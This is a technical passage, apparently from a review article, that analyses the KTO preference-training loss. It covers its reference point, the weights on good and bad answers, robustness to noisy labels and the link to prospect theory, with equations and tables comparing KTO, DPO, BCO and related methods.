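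In the earlier case, training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 nats and that of the rejected one by 15. With β at 0.1, the scores are −0.5 and −1.5, and the DPO loss is 0.31. Cross-entropy without a shift is 1.18. Moving the reference point to the midpoint, −1, reduces it to 0.95. The bound is still far above the DPO loss, but it no longer penalises the policy for making both answers less likely.

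For unpaired data, BCO sets its reference point δ halfway between the average score of the good answers and the average score of the bad ones, and smooths it with a moving average over batches. Unlike KTO, it uses each prompt's own answer and allows δ to be negative.

### The dispute over negative reference points

Jung and colleagues argue that KTO hinders training by preventing the reference point z₀ from going below zero. If the answers in the dataset resemble samples from the reference model, their average implied reward is minus a KL divergence, so it should fall below zero as the policy moves away from that model. In their view, KTO ties this average to the reference point by pushing the rewards of good answers above it and those of bad answers below it. If the reference point can't go below zero, the policy stays too close to the reference model.

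KTO's gradient doesn't hold the average log-ratio at any particular value, because z₀ affects only the strength of each push. But z₀ can't go below zero, and this can still unbalance training. Suppose the log-ratios of good answers have fallen to −10 nats and those of bad answers to −40. With β at 0.1 and z₀ at 0, KTO pushes a good answer up at 79 per cent of the maximum strength and a bad one down at 7 per cent, so it continues to raise good answers but almost stops lowering bad ones. If z₀ were at the midpoint, −25, it would push both at 60 per cent.

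Jung and colleagues ran KTO through Hugging Face's TRL library and found that its reference point collapsed to zero during training. This may not be a software fault, because they had first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers from the same dataset, and Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the estimate to approach zero in that case. The two groups disagree about whether the collapse does harm.

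To measure the effect of the shift, Jung and colleagues trained two Llama and two Qwen models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and Capybara. They repeated each run with three random seeds and used GPT-4o to compare the models' answers with the preferred answers in the test data. Plain cross-entropy, with δ at 0, always beat SFT but generally did worse than DPO. Adding the midpoint shift improved it notably, and in most cases it then matched DPO. KTO also beat SFT but usually did worse than DPO.

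They then used HelpSteer2, in which people rate the helpfulness of individual answers. For BCO and KTO, a score of 4 counted as good and anything lower as bad. For DPO, the higher-scoring answer in each pair counted as preferred. BCO beat DPO on all four models, but KTO did so only on the smaller ones.

Adding the shift to cross-entropy changes nothing else, so comparing the results with and without it gives good evidence that the reference point matters. The comparison between BCO and KTO is harder to interpret, because BCO also replaces σ with log σ, which saturates on only one side. The methods also used the same settings, including the learning rate, except for the number of epochs, and these shared settings may have hurt KTO's performance.

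The bound also assumes that good and bad answers belong to the same prompts. Real users may give most of their negative ratings to one kind of task, and a classifier could then learn to recognise the task instead of the answer's quality. In the first version of their paper, Jung and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to bad answers on the kinds of prompts that also received good ones. They compared a small model, StableLM-2-1.6B, with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When trained with plain cross-entropy, the small model won 12.2 per cent of comparisons. Adding the shift raised this to 13.8 per cent, adding the correction for prompts instead raised it to 14.8, and using both raised it to 16.2.

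### Simpler averages and smaller units

The reference point can also be a plain average of the implied rewards of the actual answers in a batch. This average needs no mismatched pairs and can be negative. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to adapt KTO to diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in parallel instead of writing it token by token. Calculating the exact probability of an answer is impractical for these models, so the method estimates a lower bound on its logarithm from random samples.

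In slides from 2026, Jindal and colleagues report how this reference point affected the trained model's win rate against the original LLaDA-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4o mini as judge.

| β | Learning rate | No reference point | Batch average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.6 | 65.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.4 | 64.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 55.5 | 64.8 | 9.3 |

The gain grows with β and with the learning rate, as the gradient formula predicts, since a higher β narrows the steep part of the curve and a higher learning rate usually moves the implied rewards further. But the gain may not carry over to ordinary language models, because the log-probabilities here are noisy estimates, and subtracting the batch average also removes any error shared across a batch.

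Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) keep the KL reference point but apply it to parts of an answer. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, they train models to write programs and label each function by running tests on it. To the usual KTO loss on the whole program, they add a loss that compares each function's implied reward with a reference point for functions. A function has fewer tokens than a program, so its implied reward usually moves less and is less likely to saturate. Their comparison with ordinary KTO also adds the function labels, so it can't show how much the separate reference point contributes.

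A batch average is skewed towards the more common label when the labels are very unbalanced. If a batch contains three bad answers at −10 nats for every good one at 10, the average is −5. BCO averages each group separately and takes the midpoint, which here is 0. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* that BCO's reference point drifts towards the more common label. Its formula shouldn't have this problem, but the estimate is still noisy when a batch has only one or two examples of the rarer label.

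Ma and colleagues adapt a model to one person by treating that person's writing as good answers and other people's as bad ones, so the bad answers usually far outnumber the good. They keep a separate moving average for each group and set the reference point halfway between them. Without these averages, their method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning when there were 1.5 times as many bad answers as good ones and little writing from the person. The averages made the method much less sensitive to the imbalance, although they made less difference once the person had supplied enough text.

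## What do the desirable and undesirable weights do?

The KTO loss of Ethayarajh and colleagues weights each answer by its label, with λ_D for desirable answers and λ_U for undesirable ones, whereas the loss-aversion multiplier in prospect theory depends on whether an outcome is above or below the reference point.

### Labels instead of gains and losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the two schemes to coincide once the model converges, but acknowledge that they differ during training. The table shows how much each scheme would multiply an example's effect on the model, using the 1992 median of 2.25 for loss aversion.

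| Label | Implied reward | Weight follows the sign (prospect theory) | Weight follows the label (KTO with λ_D = 1, λ_U = 2.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Above the reference point | 1 | 1 |
| Good | Below the reference point | 2.25 | 1 |
| Bad | Above the reference point | 1 | 2.25 |
| Bad | Below the reference point | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The two schemes agree on answers already on the correct side of the reference point and disagree on the rest, which the model still has to learn. A weight that followed the sign would push hard on good answers that had become too unlikely, but not on bad answers that had become too likely. KTO's weights are more useful to a developer who wants to suppress bad answers, but they are further from prospect theory. Training may never reach the state in which the two schemes coincide. For example, if the log-ratios of good answers fall below zero, those answers stay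 on the wrong side of the reference point, which can't be negative.

Only the ratio of the two weights matters much, because doubling both does at most what raising the learning rate would do. Developers therefore usually leave one weight at 1 and adjust the other.

### The weights as costs of errors

Suppose many people rate the same answer and a share p of them call it good. Let u be β times the implied reward minus the reference point. The average loss on the answer is

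$$p\,\lambda_D\big(1-\sigma(u)\big) + (1-p)\,\lambda_U\,\sigma(u) \;=\; p\,\lambda_D + \big[(1-p)\,\lambda_U - p\,\lambda_D\big]\,\sigma(u)$$

Training can change only σ(u), which rises as the answer becomes more likely. If the term in square brackets is negative, a higher σ(u) reduces the loss and KTO makes the answer more likely. If the term is positive, KTO makes it less likely. KTO therefore raises the answer when

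$$p > \frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_D + \lambda_U}$$

With equal weights, KTO raises an answer's probability only if more than half of people call it good. With λ_D at 1 and λ_U at 2.25, that threshold rises to 69 per cent. Neither β nor the reference point affects the threshold, because they change the upward and downward pushes by the same factor.

The same formula appears in cost-sensitive classification, where one kind of mistake is worse than another. If blocking a genuine email is nine times as bad as letting spam through, a filter should block a message only when the chance that it is spam exceeds 90 per cent. In KTO, the weights are the penalties for the two kinds of error, since the loss approaches λ_D when the model makes a good answer very unlikely and λ_U when it makes a bad answer very likely.

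*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) makes a similar connection. It adapts KTO to a classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, and compares λ_D and λ_U with the class weights that developers can add to binary cross-entropy. The two losses still use the weights differently. Weighted cross-entropy is lowest at

$$\sigma(u) = \frac{p\,\lambda_D}{p\,\lambda_D + (1-p)\,\lambda_U}$$

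so if 60 per cent of people call an answer good and the weights are equal, cross-entropy raises the answer until σ(u) reaches 0.6 and then stops. KTO has no such stopping point. It keeps raising the answer, ever more weakly, as the curve flattens. Changing the weights moves the stopping point in cross-entropy, whereas in KTO it can reverse the direction of training.

Most datasets contain only one rating of each answer, so in practice p is the share of good labels among answers so similar that the model can only raise or lower them together. A flexible model can tell many answers apart and fit each label separately, and the weights then have less effect on what it learns. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses a related limit in much simpler classifiers. Raising the weight on one class generally reduces errors on that class and increases them on the other. But if the model has too many parameters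 for the size of the rarer class, no ratio of weights makes the two error rates equal. Language models have far more parameters than KTO has examples, although a single pass through the data gives them less chance to memorise individual labels.

### Unequal numbers of good and bad answers

When one label is more common than the other, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

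$$1 \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \;\le\; \frac{3}{2}$$

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of good and bad examples. The February 2024 version set the upper limit at 4/3, and Hugging Face still recommends that range. At the start of training, every example is at the reference point and only its weight affects the strength of its push, so the ratio compares the total upward push with the total downward push.

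Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of good and bad labels, and a developer discards 90 per cent of the good ones at random. A type of answer that had 50 good labels and 50 bad ones now has 5 good and 50 bad. With equal weights, KTO would lower its probability, and would raise the probability only of answers that originally had more than 91 per cent good labels. Setting λ_D to 10 restores the original threshold of one half, because 5 good labels at a weight of 10 balance 50 bad ones at a weight of 1. Setting λ_D to 13.33, the upper limit in the February version, lowers the threshold to 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The current limit allows a weight of 15, which lowers it to 40 per cent.

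This correction makes sense when the imbalance comes from how the developer collected the data, but good labels may also be rare because the model's answers are poor. If people reject ten answers for every one they approve, a λ_D of 10 puts the threshold at 1/11, the overall share of good labels. KTO then makes any type of answer that does better than average more likely, even if most people dislike it. That could be a reasonable way to start improving a weak model, but it is a different goal from producing answers that people approve of.

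Ethayarajh and colleagues tested an extreme imbalance on Llama-7B by discarding 90 per cent of the desirable answers and keeping all the undesirable ones. With λ_D set to 13.33 and λ_U to 1, the model still outperformed DPO. They found a similar trend when they discarded undesirable answers instead, and they report that the best weights differ between models and datasets.

The experiment is good evidence that KTO doesn't need both a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt, since most of the remaining examples were no longer paired. It is weaker evidence about the weights, because Ethayarajh and colleagues adjusted them whenever they removed data, so the results don't separate the effect of the weights from KTO's tolerance of missing examples. DPO was also a weak baseline on Llama-7B, where it did badly without SFT and added little after it.

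*From Baselines to Preferences* (2026) compares KTO, DPO and ORPO on classifying texts about mental health, and tests rebalanced training data as a separate condition. According to the paper, preference methods can be very sensitive to the mix of classes, so a gain from rebalancing shouldn't be counted as a gain from better optimisation.

A large weight also makes training noisier. With one good answer for every ten bad ones, a random batch of 32 contains about three good answers, each weighted 13 times as heavily as a bad one. About one batch in twenty contains no good answers. The weight restores the balance on average, but it can't replace what the model would have learned from the discarded answers.

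### Changing the weight on balanced data

Ethayarajh and colleagues also varied λ_D while keeping λ_U at 1, training Zephyr-β-SFT on UltraFeedback with equal numbers of good and bad answers. The table adds the threshold that each value of λ_D implies.

| λ_D | Share of good labels needed to raise an answer | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 30.5 | 47.0 |
| 0.75 | 57% | 50.6 | 52.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 52.6 | 53.5 |
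| 1.33 | 43% | 45.4 | 52.0 |
| 2 | 33% | 45.3 | 43.0 |

Equal weights did best on both benchmarks. Most of the differences on GSM8K are within the margin of error if the test used 200 questions, and even the 10.5-point drop at a weight of 2 is only just outside it. The differences on BBH are larger. A weight of 0.5 lowered the score by 22 points, and a weight of 1.33 lowered it by 7.

The two middle rows do not fit the tuning rule well. A weight of 1.33 is inside the recommended range and a weight of 0.75 is outside it, yet 0.75 scored 5 points higher on BBH and the same on GSM8K. A mild preference for avoiding losses therefore did at least as well here as a mild preference for gains, but a strong preference for avoiding losses did worse. To match the loss aversion of the median student in 1992, λ_D would have to be about 0.44, slightly below the value at which the BBH score fell sharply.

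The score barely moved when the weight fell from 1 to 0.75, then dropped by 20 points at 0.5. The model may have become worse at reasoning, or it may have stopped giving answers in the format the test requires. Repeated training runs would show whether the drop is reliable.

The best ratio also changed with the data. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed examples from their mixture of SHP, Anthropic-HH and OpenAssistant to unbalance the labels, a ratio of 4:3 in favour of good answers worked best, whichever label was rarer. On unbalanced versions of UltraFeedback, 1:1 worked best. The recommended range covers both ratios, so it is better treated as a starting point for a search than as a property of human feedback. The best ratio also depends on the loss, since the version of KTO without a reference model did best on UltraFeedback with a λ_D of 1.75.

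### Why the recommended weights favour gains

At the upper end of the recommended range, bad answers have two-thirds as much total weight as good ones. In prospect theory, the median person gives losses 2.25 times as much weight as gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that their range implies greater sensitivity to gains than to losses, the reverse of prospect theory's value function.

They explain this by saying that making a bad answer less likely helps only to the extent that it makes good answers relatively more likely. Suppose a model gives a good answer a probability of 0.4, a bad one 0.4 and a nonsensical one 0.2. If training halves the probability of the bad answer and the other two share the difference in proportion to their original probabilities, the good answer rises to 0.53 and the nonsensical one to 0.27. If training instead raises the good answer to 0.6, both of the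 others become less likely. A real model has a vast number of possible answers, so making one bad answer less likely may mostly raise the probability of others that nobody has rated. Hugging Face notes that some users have successfully trained on rejected answers alone, but advises a cautious learning rate.

Jindal and colleagues found a related asymmetry in LLaDA-8B-Instruct. They removed different amounts of good or bad data from a set of about 13,500 examples, adjusting the weights each time so that λ_D·n_D equalled λ_U·n_U. Removing good examples lowered the model's win rate much more than removing bad ones, which they compare with the gain sensitivity in the KTO paper. But the two groups had equal total weight in every run, so the result shows how much the model learns from each kind of example. Good examples could be more informative without deserving more weight. Jindal and colleagues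 leave a principled choice of weights to future work.

Several descriptions of KTO present it as loss-averse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says a thumbs-down should produce a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up, then gives 1.0 as the default for both weights. With those defaults, the two labels produce equally strong gradients at the same distance from the reference point. Hugging Face's documentation also says the weighting reflects human loss aversion, but elsewhere on the same page it describes the weights as a way to counter unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, which is closer to how the recommended settings work.

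*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) defends loss-averse weighting. It argues that a bad label rules out a region of possible answers, while a good label only weakly indicates one acceptable answer among many, and that KTO's asymmetric weights implicitly reflect this. However, KTO's default weights are equal, and its recommended asymmetry favours good labels. The data-removal experiment by Jindal and colleagues is also evidence against the claim that bad labels are more informative, at least for their model and dataset.

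For tasks where avoiding bad outcomes matters most, such as preventing toxic answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues make an exception and suggest giving bad examples more total weight than good ones. Under the threshold formula, a developer who wants KTO to make an answer more likely only if more than 90 per cent of people find it acceptable would set λ_U to nine times λ_D. These weights reflect how much harm the developer thinks each kind of error does, and need not match the loss aversion of the people who supplied the labels.

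*GuardPaint* (2026), a method for making image generators safer, used weights of this kind in its version of KTO: 1 for safe images, 5 for nudity and 12 for violence. With these weights, the formula gives thresholds of 83 per cent for images that might contain nudity and 92 per cent for those that might be violent. *GuardPaint* replaced KTO with BCO after problems in training. Its version of KTO also differed from the ordinary one in its measure of reward and its reference point, so the switch isn't evidence against heavy weights on undesirable examples.

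Weights can't help much when the bad labels are unreliable, because λ_U changes the influence of correct and incorrect labels alike. Ma and colleagues had this problem in their work on personalisation. They labelled other people's writing as bad, but much of it suited the user too. Even with equal numbers of good and bad examples, KTO had lower ROUGE-1 scores, which measure single-word overlap, than ordinary fine-tuning on each user's own writing in all five of their tasks.

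Ma and colleagues' own method estimates how much the user's preferences overlap with other people's and subtracts a matching share of the loss on bad answers. It outperformed fine-tuning on every task by the same measure, though its curve and reference point also differ from KTO's.

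## Why might KTO tolerate noisy and contradictory labels?

Splitting a preference pair into one good and one bad label discards the comparison, yet KTO did about as well as DPO on data split this way. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute part of this result to data efficiency, but KTO also outperformed DPO when it saw only one answer per prompt. They therefore offer two theoretical explanations. A model can fit people's preferences without maximising the value they get from its answers, and KTO ignores some of the noisy and contradictory labels in real feedback.

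### Ignoring the hardest examples

As an answer's implied reward moves far above or below the reference point, the answer's effect on the model tends to zero. This is Proposition 4.1 of the KTO paper, and it follows from the gradient formula. The current version of the paper adds the mild condition that the gradient of the answer's log-probability stays bounded. With β at 0.1, an example 36 nats from the reference point gets a tenth of the gradient weight of one at the reference point.

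If a rater mistakenly marks a poor answer as good, the label therefore has little effect once the model has learned from similar answers to give that answer a very low probability. In robust statistics, a method is "redescending" if an outlier's influence falls back to zero as the outlier becomes more extreme. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) applies this idea to preference training and notes that over 20 per cent of the labels in preference datasets may be wrong.

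KTO ignores hard but correct labels for the same reason. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest lowering β to address underfitting. This lets more of the hard examples influence training, but also more of the mislabelled ones.

The protection also takes effect late. At the start of training every example is at the reference point, so wrong labels affect the model at full strength. Their influence starts to fade only after correct labels have moved the model a long way, and a single epoch doesn't revisit the early mislabeled examples.

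The KTO paper's experiments suggest that ignoring examples far from the reference point explains little of KTO's lead over DPO on UltraFeedback. With β at 0.01, an example has to be 176 nats from the reference point before its effect on the gradient halves, so KTO probably ignored very few examples. It still beat DPO on GSM8K by about as much as it did with the default β.

Ignoring suspicious examples can help in other methods. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives less weight to preference pairs whose ranking a small change to the model could easily reverse, and finds that wrong labels are especially common among them. Its method ranked test pairs more accurately than methods designed for noisy labels, both when the researchers flipped labels at random and when the flips depended on answer length. Its criterion differs from KTO's, so these results support the general idea more than KTO's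 version of it.

### Preferences and values

Theorem 4.2 concerns the difference between what people prefer and how much they value it. Suppose two answers to a prompt have true rewards of 1 and 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people pick the first 73 per cent of the time. Adding 3 to both rewards changes neither this percentage nor the policy that solves the RLHF objective. But with β at 1 and the reference point at 0, it raises the answers' values under the logistic value function from 0.73 and 0.50 to 0.98 and 0.95. Fitting the preferences perfectly therefore doesn't establish how much people value each answer.

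The current version of the theorem assumes that the reference point stays fixed when the rewards shift. Without that assumption, the result can fail. If the reference point is the average reward of answers to the same prompt, as in the current definition of a human-aware loss, adding 3 to all those rewards also raises the reference point by 3, so the values don't change. The February 2024 version didn't need the assumption because its reference point was the average reward over all prompts. Adding 3 to the rewards for one prompt in a hundred would raise that average by only 0.03.

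Even with a fixed reference point, the theorem doesn't give KTO an advantage. KTO calculates its reward from the policy, and both sets of true rewards lead to the same ideal policy, so KTO can't distinguish between them either. Labels could supply the missing information if people judged each answer on its own merits. In the comparisons with DPO, however, KTO used labels made by splitting preference pairs, which don't contain that information.

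Ethayarajh and colleagues say the theorem helps explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4. But the human judges, like GPT-4, chose between two answers, so both leads measure preferences. The difference between the leads is also only about as large as its standard error.

### When people disagree

Theorem 4.3 covers a prompt with two possible answers, A and B, on which people disagree. Suppose 60 per cent prefer A, 40 per cent prefer B, and β is 0.1. The DPO loss is lowest when

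$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/0.1}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)} \approx 58\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}$$

DPO therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by about 58. If the reference model made B more than 58 times as likely as A, the ideal DPO policy still favours B, the minority's choice. For example, a reference model that gives A 1 per cent and B 99 per cent leads to a policy that gives A 37 per cent and B 63 per cent.

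A factor of 58 is only about 4 nats, which is small for long texts. Two 300-token answers differ by this factor if the average token's probability differs by 1.4 per cent.

It isn't clear that DPO makes a mistake here. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove that RLHF has the same ideal policy, which balances people's preferences against staying close to the reference model. A 60:40 split is weak evidence for A, and β determines how much it counts. Lowering β to 0.05 raises the factor from 58 to about 3,300, so a developer who wants the majority to prevail can lower β. Whether the reference model should carry any weight depends on why it gives B a higher probability, which may be only because B is shorter or more conventionally worded.

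The problem in the theorem also seems to account for few of DPO's failures in practice. Chen and colleagues measured how often a model gives the preferred answer the higher probability, though they don't recommend this as a test of a model's quality. On one dataset, a DPO-trained version of Zephyr did so for 42 per cent of pairs. A model that optimised the DPO loss perfectly would do so for between 90 and 100 per cent, depending on β, with a median of 99. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from training that doesn't reach DPO's optimum. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reverses the reference model's ranking of two answers.

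The claim about KTO has changed twice. The February 2024 version assumed an even split between two people with contradictory preferences. It claimed that DPO could, in the worst case, make both people worse off by moving probability to other answers, while KTO would leave the policy unchanged. With an even split, KTO's loss is the same for every policy, so the bad policy minimizes KTO's loss just as it minimizes DPO's. DPO also leaves the policy unchanged if training starts from the reference model.

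A later version introduced the majority and claimed that the optimal KTO policy would always produce the majority's answer. This isn't true in general if the reference point is the exact KL divergence. Suppose the reference model favours B by 40 nats, with the same 60:40 split and β at 0.1. A policy that always produces A has a total loss of 0.90 on the two answers, compared with 0.85 for one that produces A and B equally often. The second policy has a lower loss because its reference point is lower, which makes A count as a large gain.

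The current text makes a weaker claim, which is correct. If the reference point stays fixed during an update and the two weights are equal, the update makes A more likely relative to B. But the theorem now compares KTO's next update with DPO's final policy. Starting from the reference model, DPO's first update also favours A. The difference is that DPO stops once A's implied reward is about 4 nats higher than B's, while KTO keeps favouring A.

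### Symmetric losses

Classification theory offers another explanation for KTO's tolerance of noise. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals the same constant K for every z. KTO's loss with equal weights is symmetric because it is σ(−βz) for an answer labeled good and σ(βz) for one labeled bad, and these always add up to 1. In classification research, this is called the sigmoid loss.

Suppose each label has a probability ε of being wrong. The average loss is then

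$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon K$$

The right-hand side is the loss on clean labels, scaled down, plus a constant. If ε is below one half, any policy with a lower loss on clean labels also has a lower loss on noisy ones.

In KTO, a wrong label reverses the direction of an example's gradient without changing its size. If two out of ten labels on similar answers are wrong, they cancel two of the correct ones, and the other six still move the model in the right direction.

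Wrong labels don't cancel as neatly in DPO. Once a pair's scaled margin reaches 2, a correct label has a relative gradient weight of 0.12 and a wrong one has 0.88. If 20 per cent of labels are wrong, their combined weight is nearly twice that of the correct ones, and the margin shrinks. Robust DPO, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes, fixes this by subtracting the expected contribution of the wrong labels, but the developer has to know what share of labels are wrong. The same correction would only rescale a symmetric loss and add a constant, so KTO doesn't need it.

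*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang et al., 2025) develops this argument for preference pairs. Its method, SymPO, replaces the logistic loss in DPO with a symmetric one. The paper proves that the reward function that minimizes this loss on noisy labels still ranks answers correctly, and that a policy based on it improves on the reference model. The proof assumes unlimited data that cover every pair of answers, and labeling errors that don't depend on the content of the answers.

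SymPO can also handle one-sided errors, such as when annotators make more mistakes if the first answer is the better one. Swapping the two answers reverses the label, so the errors average out over both orders. KTO labels single answers, which can't be swapped, so this part of the proof doesn't apply to it. If 60 per cent of people like an answer but 30 per cent of those people mistakenly label it bad, only 42 per cent of its labels are good, and KTO makes a popular answer less likely. If random errors instead affected 20 per cent of both good and bad labels, 56 per cent would be good, and KTO would still make the answer more likely.

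Nishimori and colleagues tested their method first on pairs of handwritten digits, where the higher digit was usually the preferred one, and then on Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct. They flipped up to 40 per cent of the training labels. The table shows how often the trained model identified the higher digit and, for the two language datasets, how often GPT-4o mini preferred the model's answer to a reference answer.

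| Loss | Digits, no flips | Digits, 40% flipped | Anthropic-HH, no flips | Anthropic-HH, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (used in DPO) | 89.8 | 58.3 | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 68.8 | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |
| Ramp | 92.2 | 70.8 | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Straight line | 77.7 | 61.6 | – | – | – | – |

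Accuracy fell less with the sigmoid loss than with the logistic loss in every test. On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss's lead over DPO grew from 3.0 points with no flipped labels to 5.2 points with 40 per cent flipped. More than half of the final lead existed before Nishimori and colleagues added any noise, perhaps because the original labels contained errors or because the loss worked better for some other reason. The ten random seeds behind each win rate varied only the sampling of answers, so the results don't show how much repeated training runs would differ.

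Symmetry alone isn't enough for good results. The straight-line loss is symmetric but did much worse on clean digits, and the ramp loss, a straight slope with flat ends, did no better than DPO on Anthropic-HH with 40 per cent of labels flipped. Even with the sigmoid loss, the score on the digits fell by 22 points. With 40 per cent of labels wrong, the useful part of the average gradient shrinks to a fifth, and a limited dataset may have too few examples to average out the noise.

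### No finite optimum

Tolerance of wrong labels has a price, because KTO treats a narrow majority and a near-unanimous one as reasons to go equally far. With 60 per cent good labels, equal weights and a fixed z₀, KTO's average loss is

$$0.6 - 0.2\,\sigma(u)$$

where u is again β times the distance from the reference point. The loss falls towards 0.4 as u grows but never reaches it, so there is no best value of u. Cross-entropy stops at u = log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, which is about 4 nats above the reference point with β at 0.1.

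| u | Nats above z₀ (β = 0.1) | KTO loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 0.41 | 4 | 0.480 | 0.673 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.424 | 0.927 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.401 | 2.007 |

Nishimori and colleagues note that symmetric losses preserve the ranking of answers but don't recover the size of their rewards. Their theorem applies to an exact optimum and also to a series of solutions whose loss approaches the lowest possible value.

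The size of the majority among an answer's labels does affect how fast KTO changes that answer's probability. At the reference point, an answer with 95 per cent good labels gets 4.5 times as strong a push as one with 60 per cent. How far each answer's implied reward then moves depends on the learning rate, the number of epochs and how quickly the value curve flattens. The implied reward has an upper limit because an answer's probability can't exceed 1, but for a long answer that limit can be hundreds of nats away.

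DPO has the same problem when each pair has only one label. Chen and colleagues point out that its ideal probability ratio is infinite if everyone prefers the same answer, and a single vote looks the same as unanimity. When they wrote, most preference datasets used one rater per pair or gave only the overall result. DPO's stopping point therefore matters mainly when a dataset records disagreement or the model treats similar pairs alike.

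### Tests with wrong labels

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend DPO for preference data with little noise or contradiction and KTO for data with more. They also suggest that noise helps explain KTO's success on UltraFeedback, although they didn't measure how noisy the dataset's labels were. A direct test would be to flip a known share of KTO's labels and compare the loss in performance with DPO's. Published experiments with flipped labels have mostly compared DPO with its own variants.

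Those experiments show that wrong labels harm DPO, but by widely varying amounts. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), flipping 40 per cent of the pairs lowered the share that DPO ranked correctly from 63.6 to 55.2 per cent. *ROPO* (2024) reports that flipping 20 per cent lowered DPO's win rate by 14.4 per cent, while its own method lost at most 2.4 per cent. ROPO's loss mixes the logistic and sigmoid curves, but the method also filters out suspicious pairs and generates new answers, so its smaller decline can't be attributed to the loss alone.

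The length of training may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. In *ROPO*'s experiments, DPO generally did worse after a second or third epoch on noisy labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found the opposite with a small Qwen model on UltraFeedback. In comparisons with a DPO model trained on the original labels, its DPO model at the highest flip rate won 26.4 per cent after one epoch and 34.5 per cent after two. Robust DPO barely helped after one epoch but raised the two-epoch result to 40.0 per cent. It is therefore uncertain whether training KTO for more epochs, the other proposed remedy for underfitting, would make wrong labels more harmful.

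*SeaPO* (2025) comes closer to testing KTO. It trained models on pairs in which both answers might be correct, so the "rejected" label was often undeserved. KTO improved the model modestly, while DPO's results fluctuated slightly. When *SeaPO* deliberately added more errors to the rejected answers, DPO improved by almost 4 points, and KTO did better still. These results fit the view that KTO is less sensitive to poor data, but ambiguous pairs aren't the same as randomly flipped labels.

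Real labelling mistakes are rarely random. Nishimori and colleagues expect annotators to make more errors when two answers are similar, a case their proof doesn't cover. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with automatic graders, finds that standard corrections for noisy labels work when the error rate depends only on the true label, but fail when it depends on the question. KTO did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on Ma and colleagues' personalisation data, where the wrong labels weren't random.

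KTO also has no way to correct a wrong label. *PLC-DPO* (2026) criticises several methods for this, including KTO, because they change the loss but accept the recorded labels. Its method estimates whether a pair's label is right, reversed or uninformative. In the Qwen experiment, this method won 32.6 per cent of comparisons after one epoch at the highest flip rate, compared with 26.4 per cent for DPO.

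## Does prospect theory explain KTO's results?

Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that the training losses they studied "work in part because they reflect human biases in decision-making". If this causal claim is right, a loss should train better models when its curve matches the way people value outcomes than when it doesn't.

Prospect theory could also be relevant to KTO without explaining its results. Nobody disputes that it inspired the design, since Ethayarajh and colleagues started from the 1992 value function and replaced its parts. It may also describe the loss, if KTO's curve has the features that psychologists find in people. Neither would establish that prospect theory is why KTO works, because a good design can come from a poor analogy, and a curve can resemble human psychology but work for an unrelated reason. But if the description is wrong, the causal claim has little support.

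### Changing the shape of the curve

To test the S-curve, Ethayarajh and colleagues retrained Zephyr-β-SFT on UltraFeedback with two other value functions. One was log σ, the curve in DPO, which is concave everywhere, flattening for gains but staying steep for losses. The other was a straight line, the value function of someone indifferent to risk. For bad answers, a gain means training has pushed the answer below the reference point.

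| Benchmark | KTO (S-curve) | KTO, concave | KTO, straight line | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 58.6 | 58.3 | 57.3 | 58.2 |
| GSM8K | 53.5 | 42.5 | 42.0 | 40.0 |
| HumanEval | 30.9 | 30.6 | 28.8 | 30.1 |
| BBH | 52.6 | 43.2 | 6.1 | 44.1 |
| TyDi QA | 31.2 | 36.6 | 33.6 | 36.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.5 | 7.4 | 10.3 | 7.8 |
| Average | 39.9 | 36.4 | 29.7 | 36.1 |

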